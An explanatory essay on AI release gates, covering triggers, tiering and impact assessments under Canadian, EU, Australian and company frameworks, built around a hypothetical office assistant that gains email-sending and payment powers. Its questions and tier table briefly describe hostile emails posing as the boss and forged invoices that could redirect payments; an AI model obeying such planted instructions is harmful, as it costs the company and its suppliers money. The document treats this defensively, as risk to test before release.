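# AI release gates: requiring an impact assessment before new capabilities go live

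## Release gates and why governance work falls behind

A release gate is a point in the development of an AI system that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. Its purpose is to make somebody examine how a new capability could affect people before it reaches them. Companies that build AI use release gates, and so do some of the companies and public bodies that buy it. Other fields used similar checks first. The United States has required environmental studies before major federal projects since 1970, and manufacturers and software firms later built checkpoints into product development. AI developers began publishing comparable rules in 2023.

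Much of the difficulty is timing. The team building a feature usually has a launch date, but the people assessing it have to wait until it is finished enough to test.

Suppose a company uses an AI office assistant, built on a large language model, that reads employees' email and drafts replies. An employee reads each draft and presses "send". The vendor plans an update that will let the assistant send email by itself and pay invoices from a company account. The underlying model may stay the same, but it will have access to the outgoing mail server and the bank.

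A *capability* here is something a system can do in actual use, which depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that better prompting or a connection to external tools can significantly change what a model can do without further training. *Release* means making a capability available for use, whether a developer launches a model to the public or an IT department switches on a feature for one office.

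A *release criterion* is a condition that a gate checks, and two kinds matter most here. An *impact assessment* is a structured account, written before use, of who a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. An *oversight assessment* checks that named people can notice, interrupt and reverse what the system does. For the office assistant, an impact assessment might find that a missed payment could leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff. The oversight assessment would check whether anyone in accounts would notice a wrong payment, could stop the next one, and could get the money back. While the assistant only drafted email, most of this oversight came from a person having to press "send", a step that the update removes.

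### Blocking and advising

An organisation has a release gate only if it holds back any new AI feature whose review is unfavourable or unfinished by launch day. If it launches such features anyway, its reviews are only advisory, even if every feature gets one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how release decisions are supposed to work in established risk management. The organisation compares the measured risk with criteria it set beforehand, and releases the product only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. A developer that still cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level should halt deployment, or recall a model already on the market.

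An adviser who can't block a release can still improve a gate. Campos and colleagues want a senior executive who runs the risk process and challenges management's decisions but does not make them, because a person who does both has a conflict of interest. Someone else needs the power to block a release, and the rules have to say who.

### Where gating comes from

The oldest model is an environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. It was the first US federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach, according to the entry *National Environmental Policy Act* in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). NEPA requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects for any major action that would significantly affect the human environment.

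NEPA does not require an agency to stop a project. It "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", a Supreme Court phrase quoted in Holland & Hart's *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026). The Court went further in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The agency that approved the line had not studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining in detail, saying it had no power to prevent them. A lower court threw out the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, and the majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the decision fairly narrowly and argues that courts can still police inadequate impact statements.

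NEPA is therefore stronger than advice but weaker than a full gate, because a project can be held up over a missing or deficient impact statement but not over the harm the statement describes. A release criterion that reads "impact assessment complete" has the same limit, since a team can satisfy it with a document that describes serious harm and still ship. Adding "and approved by the head of risk" gives that person the power to refuse. Even a requirement without approval may do some good. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) concede in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact statements have not solved environmental degradation, but report that observers credit them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values.

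The word "gate" comes from product development. The management scholar Robert Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, dates the term "Stage-Gate" to 1988. The method cuts a project into stages of work and puts a decision before each one. The project team brings specified deliverables to the gate, senior managers judge them against criteria, and the output is one of four decisions:

- *Go*, with people and money for the next stage.
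- *Kill*.
- *Hold*.
- *Recycle*, which sends the team back to do more work.

This gate can block a project because the managers around the table control the resources it needs. But Cooper's criteria concern whether a product is ready and worth the company's money, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it affects either of those. In a later article, Cooper called the stage-gate processes of the time too time-consuming and bureaucratic, a complaint people still make about AI governance. He proposed "fuzzy" gates that would be situational and conditional.

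Software firms applied the idea to security. Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory in 2004. According to Lipner and Howard's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), a central security team assigned each product team an adviser at the start of the project, and the two agreed on the requirements the software had to meet before it could ship. Near the end, reviewers from outside the product team carried out a Final Security Review, which every covered product needed before it could ship. Lipner and Howard say the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gave top management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack. The first such review had a significant effect on the settings Windows Server 2003 shipped with.

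The early results were encouraging. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for that system's web server in its first two years, and the flaw was in a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard, who worked at Microsoft, thought it was too early to claim more. Some of the checks are now stricter and automated. Tools scan new code, and developers have to fix what the tools find before Microsoft approves a build for release.

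Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, applied the environmental impact assessment model to algorithms in 2018. Their proposal covered public agencies that use automated systems to help make decisions in areas such as policing and education. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish the system's purpose and reach, assess its likely effects on fairness and on affected communities, plan access for outside researchers and take public comments. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment. The proposal also drew on European data protection assessments, but Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations need not publish those.

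They also saw that a gate built into purchasing would miss systems that agencies acquired without buying them. The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After it became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it. The 2018 proposal therefore applied to any system before deployment, however the agency obtained it. Canada's government later required its own agencies to complete a checklist version of the assessment, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records.

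Developers of the most advanced models instead adopted frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy, for instance, barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

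On paper, that gate can block a release, but how firmly it does so depends on who decides what "sufficiently" means. It also covers few cases, because the thresholds mostly concern severe harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. An office assistant that pays a forged invoice would fall far below them. The useful precedents for a feature like that are the environmental impact statement and the security review.

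### Why assessment falls behind

A product launch has a date, an owner and usually revenue depending on it, while assessment work often has none of these. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is an interview study of people who work on AI ethics inside companies. They saw product innovation as the top priority at many technology firms, ahead of ethical concerns. The firms were guided by "North Star" metrics, a few headline figures that teams work to raise. Where the metric was user engagement, any recommendation that would lower it needed irrefutable numbers to support it. Several interviewees were trying to devise a fairness metric so that their work would count, and many found this inherently hard.

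*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites other interview research with a similar finding, that ethics staff struggle to get product teams to prioritise safeguards and fall back on informal ways of winning support. These accounts come from ethics staff, and a product manager might describe the same meetings differently. But the accounts fit the incentives, because everyone notices a missed launch within the week, while a prevented harm goes unseen.

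Better incentives would not close the gap entirely, because some of the evidence does not exist until late. Microsoft's Final Security Review took place two to six months before completion and required stable software, with only minimal changes remaining apart from security fixes. That was workable for a server operating system. Many software teams now build and ship changes in short fixed periods called deployment sprints. A team on two-week sprints would ship between four and thirteen times in that two-to-six-month window, so its product would never be stable long enough for this kind of review.

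How much really has to wait? Less than people tend to assume, if Campos and colleagues are right. They divide the work for a frontier model by what it depends on. Well before the final training run, a developer can:

- work out step by step how the model might cause harm;
- decide how much risk to tolerate;
- set the capability levels that will trigger safeguards;
- use scaling laws, which relate the resources spent on training to performance, to predict which levels the model will reach.

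Work on the safeguards can then begin before anyone needs them. This leaves the training period and the weeks before deployment for measuring what the model can actually do and for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe the model for dangers that nobody listed in advance. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts very long inputs. It might help with a biological weapon by using documents that the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A risk analysis that looked only at what the model had learned would miss this.

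Their framework is a proposal, so it isn't evidence that developers who plan this way finish on time, but the reasoning is persuasive. Work done early avoids the commercial pressure that builds up around a release deadline. Any remaining work falls between the finished model and its launch date, when every extra day of testing visibly delays the release. If the same few reviewers serve several teams, a queue also forms at that stage.

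In early 2002, Microsoft ran "security pushes" on products that were already far into development, squeezing into a short period work that should have been spread over the whole project. Lipner and Howard report that the pushes significantly affected the teams' plans, resources and schedules, and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

Some evidence arrives only after release. Systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability remain limited and unstandardised, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. A release gate can't require that kind of evidence in advance, but it can limit how many people the first version reaches and require someone to monitor what happens to them.

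### What to know before the assistant can pay

Before the office assistant gains its new powers, somebody at the company should be able to answer these questions:

- Which accounts can it pay from, up to what amount, and can it add a new payee without asking?
- Who could a mistake hurt besides the employee using it? Suppliers and customers never agreed to deal with an AI system, and a misdirected email may expose a colleague's private affairs.
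- How often does it get things wrong on the company's own invoices and correspondence, and how large are the worst errors?
- Can a stranger steer it? Anyone can send the company an email, and that email may contain text written to look like an instruction from the boss.
- What can staff undo? They may be able to recover a payment if they act quickly, but they cannot make a recipient forget a message.
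- Who is watching, what do they see, and how fast can they stop it? Does the answer hold at two in the morning on a Sunday, and has anyone tried it?
- Can the company switch off payments and sending while leaving drafting in place?
- What risk remains after all the safeguards, and which named person has accepted it?

The company can settle several of these on the day someone proposes the feature, because payment limits, the list of people affected and the name of the person on watch do not depend on finished code. But testers need something close to the final version to measure the error rate and resistance to hostile email, and they will have to measure both again if the vendor swaps in a newer model the week before launch.

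## Which changes must pass the gate

A two-week sprint can contain dozens of changes, and few organisations could give each one a full review. A gate therefore needs a *trigger*, a rule for which changes must be reviewed before release. A badly chosen trigger can let a dangerous change go live without anyone breaking a rule.

Suppose the company with the office assistant requires an impact assessment for "every new AI model". The update that lets the assistant send email and pay invoices runs on the same model as before, so nobody has to review it. If the vendor later swaps in a slightly cheaper model that drafts equally well, the company must do a full assessment.

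### Kinds of trigger

The new-model trigger is popular partly because it is easy to apply. Everyone knows when a new model arrives, and reviewers can plan for it. But the trigger doesn't cover changes to the tools and permissions around the model.

Some laws set thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, so it is useful as an early warning, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do and is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Compute thresholds also don't capture changes that require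 no training, such as connecting an existing model to a bank account.

A third option is to test the model and stop it if its abilities have jumped. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed the rating. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

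Capability tests track danger more closely than compute does. But someone has to run them before anyone knows whether the gate applies, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do. These tests could also miss the assistant's update, because the model alone would score the same before and after it. Testers would have to examine the whole system, with its mail server and bank access connected.

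Other rules list high-stakes uses. The AI Act's list includes screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. The list covers even simple software if it affects an important decision, but it doesn't include paying suppliers' invoices. People can also drift into a listed use without any release. If a manager forwards 200 job applications to the assistant and asks for the best ten, the company is screening applicants with AI.

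The remaining trigger is a change in what the system can access, how much it does unsupervised, or who uses it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to watch for such changes: AI agents, unlike earlier generative models, act directly on the systems they connect to. The first of their ten principles for managing agents is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A trigger on access would catch the assistant's new powers immediately, but it would miss the cheaper model, which has the same permissions but might be easier to fool with a hostile email.

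A sensible gate uses several triggers and stops any change that sets off at least one of them. This produces more false alarms than a single trigger would, so the first review has to be quick.

### How written policies draw the line

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 combines several triggers. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that the company's existing safeguards report does not address. The examples are:

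- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents for internal use only;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature or the release of its weights, if earlier reports no longer fit;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, whose capability rises unexpectedly.

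On paper, new tools can trigger a review even when the model stays the same, but only for risks of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The last item on the list is hard to apply because the developer must first find out that a small update has made a model unexpectedly capable. A footnote adds that models fine-tuned or distilled from one below the "High" level ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The obvious way to find such a reason is to run a quick test on every update. A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, says only that the company "may" run "light touch" evaluations when it updates a model.

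In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a version that covers training as well as deployment. The company does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

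The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan for. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's legal duties. A business can also take on these duties by changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one.

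This definition is based on how a change affects the earlier assessment, which is a better test than how much code it touches. But the duty to reassess applies only to high-risk systems. If the assistant was never high-risk, giving it the ability to make payments would not require a new assessment under this rule.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. Congress wrote this option, the *predetermined change control plan*, into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will build and test each one, the results each must achieve, and the benefits and risks it expects from them individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

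The maker of a heart monitor that raises too many false alarms could plan to retrain the software on data from more hospitals, and to release the new version only if it misses no more real emergencies than the old one. The plan couldn't add drug-dose recommendations, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

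Agreeing on changes in advance is probably the most useful idea here for teams that ship often, because reviewers do much of their work before the deadline pressure starts. The office assistant's reviewers could agree that its payment limit may rise from €500 to €1,000 after three months without an unrecovered mistake. But a plan covers only changes that someone can describe and test beforehand. The company also judges whether its own change has passed, so a plan with a vague pass mark would do little to constrain it.

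Organisations that buy AI may not know that a change is coming. Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* policy, agencies must screen every new use of AI during design. For uses within the policy's scope, they must finish an impact assessment before deployment and check it again after any material change in scope, usage or operation. After such a change, they must also reconsider uses that were originally outside the policy. Agencies should watch for changes by vendors, and the policy suggests a contract clause requiring vendors to provide information about updates. Without such a clause, the company with the office assistant might learn about the payment feature only after an employee has used it, too late for its gate to work.

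### Sorting changes to the office assistant

*Tiering* means matching the depth of review to the harm a change could do. The table below shows how the company might sort five changes. Scoring the possible harm is part of the impact assessment.

| Change | What is different afterwards | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the wording of a help page | Nothing that the assistant reads or does | Ordinary software checks and an entry in the change log |
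| Replace the model with a newer version, with the same permissions | Its error rate and its resistance to hostile email may shift | Repeat the standard tests and compare with the last version that reviewers assessed; move up a tier if results worsen |
| Open the assistant to the human resources department | It handles medical notes and job applications | Update the impact assessment and check for legally listed uses |
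| Let it send email without a person's approval | Nobody sees a message before it leaves | Full impact assessment and oversight assessment |
| Let it pay invoices | Mistakes and fraud can cost the company and its suppliers money | Both full assessments, tests with forged invoices, a rehearsal of stopping and recovering a payment, and a low limit at first |

A change's place in the order has little to do with how much programming it takes. Opening the assistant to another department may take an administrator one click. The fix to the help page's wording belongs in the lowest tier only because the assistant never reads that page. Adding "act without asking where possible" to the assistant's standing instructions is also a change of wording, but it could affect every message the assistant handles.

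A release that bundles several changes should get the review that its riskiest change requires. Otherwise, an update called "minor improvements" could give an AI system the ability to make payments without the review that ability requires.

### When a label moves a release outside the gate

Most disputes over labels involve more defensible choices than that crude trick. Two of the best-known cases date from the spring of 2025 and concern system cards (also called model cards), the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

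OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a safety report. A company spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The following month, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model, did not surpass OpenAI's o3 in intelligence, and matched the older GPT-4o on the company's standard safety evaluations, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*.

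If a stronger model has already passed a review for catastrophic risks, repeating the review for a weaker one may add little. But o3, the stronger model, came out two days after GPT-4.1, so the public had no system card for either when GPT-4.1 launched. The term "frontier" also compares a model with the best one available, while users are affected by how it differs from the one they had before. GPT-4.1 was faster, more efficient and better at coding than GPT-4o. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told TechCrunch that such improvements made a safety report more important.

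The "frontier" label still matters under OpenAI's current framework, which the company published the day after the launch. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, without publishing any safety information, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was experimental. Google generally published technical reports only for models it considered past that stage, as Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch.

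Google said in a statement that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its 2024 safety commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google told TIME that it had given the institute this model only after releasing it.

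The labels affected publication, with OpenAI declining to publish and Google delaying. Neither case proves that a company skipped its safety tests, but outsiders had to take the companies' word about the testing. Inside an organisation, a label can also let a change skip the assessment if the gate exempts anything called a "pilot" or "beta", even though a 40-person pilot of the office assistant would still pay real invoices.

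OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-5.1, an incremental update in November 2025, by publishing a short addendum to an existing system card. The addendum gave updated safety results, including new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. A brief report like this suits a lower tier and leaves less to argue about than a full exemption.

### Counting small changes together

Even with honest labels, a team can reach a dangerous capability through a series of small changes. Suppose the assistant's payment limit starts at €500 and the company reviews any increase of more than 25%. A team that raises the limit by 20% every two-week sprint never triggers a review, but after ten sprints the limit is roughly €3,100, about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰) times the original.

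The remedy is to compare each change with the last version that reviewers assessed, not with the previous release. The second increase would then trigger a review, because €720 is 44% above the assessed limit. In its guidance on software changes, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with its most recently cleared version. California's law similarly adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that used in the original training run.

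Most changes have no common unit of measurement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no better way to measure their combined effect.

Some changes are also dangerous only in combination. An assistant that can pay only suppliers already on file is fairly safe, and so is one that can update supplier details but not make payments. An assistant that can do both might accept a forged email with new bank details and send the next payment to a thief. Adding up the two changes' low risk scores would not reveal this, so someone has to reassess the whole system.

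Regular reviews help if the exceptions are narrow. Australian agencies must review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, but under its governance framework, it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a model about to be replaced, but if the launch slips, the old report stays in place longer than intended.

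### Having someone else classify the change

A product team that classifies its own changes has an incentive to choose the lower tier. OpenAI's framework gives the final say in ambiguous cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. This is better than leaving the decision to a team with a launch date to meet, but it works only if the group hears about the case, and teams rarely flag a change as ambiguous when they are convinced it is minor.

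Under a stronger arrangement, the product team would answer a few factual questions about every change: does it alter what the model reads, what it can access, who uses it, or whether a person approves its actions? Any "yes" would send the change to someone outside the team to classify, and that person would also check a sample of the "no" answers. Software could enforce part of this by refusing to issue new bank or email credentials without a review number. The questions would limit how many changes need classifying, which matters because the person doing it may be busy, and a queue would recreate the delay that tiering was meant to avoid.

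An internal classifier might not have changed the 2025 cases, because it works for the same company and might well have accepted "not a frontier model" or "experimental". Clearer definitions could have done more. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro subject to the gate on its first day. That definition would not have helped with GPT-4.1, since nobody disputed that OpenAI had deployed it. The pledge that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023 covered major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, so it probably would not have covered GPT-4.1. A rule that compared each release with the model it replaced would have covered it.

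## Impact assessments: what they ask and how often they are done

Most companies keep their impact assessments private. Canada's federal government publishes the questions, scoring rules and some completed forms for its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, so it is a good example to examine from start to finish.

A federal department must complete this assessment before it puts an *automated decision system* into production. These systems make or support decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit. The rule covers simple scoring formulas as well as AI, which avoids disputes over what counts as AI. It also covers systems that only assist an official, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

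The requirement comes from a directive of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees departments' spending and management. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces it to a 2017 white paper by Michael Karlin, a civil servant. Compliance has been compulsory since April 2020. At first the government reviewed the directive every six months, but this kept the responsible team constantly revising it and hindered proper consultation. The government now reviews it every two years.

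The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest amendments, defines a system as "in production" once it affects real clients, even in beta or user testing, so a department can't avoid the assessment by calling a launch a pilot. Only research systems and test environments that affect nobody are exempt.

### What the form asks

The current form, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it (mitigation). Each answer is worth points.

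| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department wants to automate, whom it serves, whether it needs new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
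| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment; how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, checks for bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, when, and what it did about their concerns | 4 | 10 |
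| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy protection | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | | **41** | **77** |

The department fills in the form at the start of design, so the team learns which safeguards to plan for, and again shortly before production, to check that the answers still describe the system the team built. It publishes the second version. After that, it must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

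A team therefore learns about most of its obligations months before launch and can arrange an expert review or an appeals process while the software is unfinished.

Departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which is harder to defend. This rule is strict on the mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but lenient on the risk questions. A team that hasn't found out whether its system could harm people with disabilities gets a lower risk score than a team that looked and found a problem. This may be tolerable in the first version, when much is still undecided, but by the second, an unknown answer to a serious question ought to delay the release.

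### From points to a level

The points for risk add up to the *raw impact score*. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off this score. The department then divides the score by 169, and the resulting percentage places the system in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

Suppose a system that recommends whether to approve disability benefits scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts it in Level III. The department has earned 65 of the 77 mitigation points, or 84%, so it qualifies for the reduction. This takes off 15% of the score, not 15 percentage points, so the score falls to 55% × 0.85 = 46.75% and the system drops to Level II.

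A department must earn at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points to get the reduction, so it gets the full reduction with 62 points and none with 61. A single answer about audit trails can therefore change the level of a system near a boundary. The reduction can move a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is below about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is below about 88%.

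Rewarding mitigation makes sense because it encourages departments to build safeguards early. But a safeguard usually makes a harm less likely without making it less severe, and good record-keeping doesn't reduce the harm to people who lose a disability benefit by mistake.

A second problem with adding up points is that harmless answers about data and project management can keep the total low even when the potential harm is serious. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions. A system with the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and on the type of decision, but zero everywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which falls in the middle of Level II. No real system would have such a lopsided profile, but the example shows how large the effect can be. A simple fix would be to set a minimum level for certain answers, so that any system capable of causing irreversible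 harm would start at Level III whatever its total.

### What each level requires

The level determines how much scrutiny the system gets and who must approve it. The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table below lists the main duties in the November 2024 draft of those amendments.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
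|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief, easy to reverse | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse, possibly ongoing | Very high, permanent |
| Expert review before production | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A public description of how the system works | The same, plus individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
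| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; staff can override it | As Level I | A person must make the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | Basic, suited to each role | As Level I | Recurring, including technical aspects | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Moving the disability benefits system from Level III to Level II means that a person no longer has to make the final decision, and that approval moves from the department's most senior official to one a rank below. The reduction depends on the department's own answers, so when mitigation points change a system's level, somebody outside the project should check those points.

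The approval rules have become stricter. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I and II systems needed no approval, so a department could publish a completed form and go ahead. An "assessment complete" criterion has the same weakness. The draft made a named official responsible for approving both the assessment and the system.

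Only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department, which comes from the Treasury Board. At Level III the deputy head decides, and may be under pressure to clear a backlog or meet a savings target. The Treasury Board also wants efficient departments, but it doesn't own the project and can refuse it more easily.

Expert review gives systems at Levels II and III some outside scrutiny, and departments must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into production. But departments choose their own reviewers, who may be civil servants or paid contractors as well as academics or researchers from a non-governmental organisation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Level I systems get no expert review, so if a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, the people most likely to notice the error will not review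 it.

Two published forms, both completed on older versions of the questionnaire, show what the levels mean. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 points, or Level I, to a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The department therefore did not have to arrange an expert review, analyse the effects on different population groups, or tell claimants about the tool. The 2024 draft would require a notice even at Level I. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the federal public works department, covers a prototype AI assistant for reducing a backlog of pay cases. PSPC completed the form at the design stage, and the prototype was rated Level II, which requires an expert review.

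### How other assessments differ

The European Union's version applies to the organisation using the system. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to do a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to price life or health insurance, must also do one. Amendments passed in 2026 moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

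In the European assessment, the organisation must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Because the assessment has no points or levels, it is harder to hide one severe harm among many harmless answers, but also harder to compare two assessments.

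The organisation sends its results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. The assessment is therefore a release gate only if the organisation's own rules make it one, although the regulator can act against a system on other grounds.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives any organisation guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. It covers benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It explains how to set thresholds for closer review and how to fit the assessment into existing risk management. Because it is guidance, an organisation can follow it selectively, and a claim to "use ISO/IEC 42005" doesn't show who reviewed the result or whether anyone could have stopped the release.

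Microsoft's internal assessment is the most closely tied to product development. Under the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, a product team completes an impact assessment early, usually while defining the product, and must get the required approvals before development starts. The team then updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. If the maker of the office assistant followed this rule, sending email without approval and paying invoices would both count as new intended uses, even if the model had not changed.

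Microsoft's form also asks about restricted and sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal position or cause physical injury. These uses go to a central office for further review. The weak point is that outsiders can see the blank template but rarely a completed form, so they can't tell how often reviewers say no.

Australia's government tool starts with a short threshold assessment. Uses that are not low risk in every category then need the full assessment, which covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and people's ability to challenge a result. The assessment becomes mandatory for all uses within the policy's scope by December 15, 2026. The policy is broader than Canada's directive, which covers only systems that make or support decisions about individuals. For example, an AI office assistant that pays suppliers would probably fall outside Canada's directive,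 since paying an invoice is not normally a decision about anyone's rights or benefits.

### How many assessments get done

Canada's impact assessments have been compulsory for more than six years, but few have been published. Mabkhout counted 32 on the government's open data portal in 2026. A separate public register lists 409 AI systems across 42 federal institutions.

Dividing one figure by the other gives about 8%, but that is not a compliance rate. Some of the 409 systems are still at an early stage, and many make no decisions about individuals. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, mainly to work more efficiently. The directive also leaves out some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency. The true rate could be much higher than 8%, but the public cannot calculate it without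 knowing how many of the systems need an assessment.

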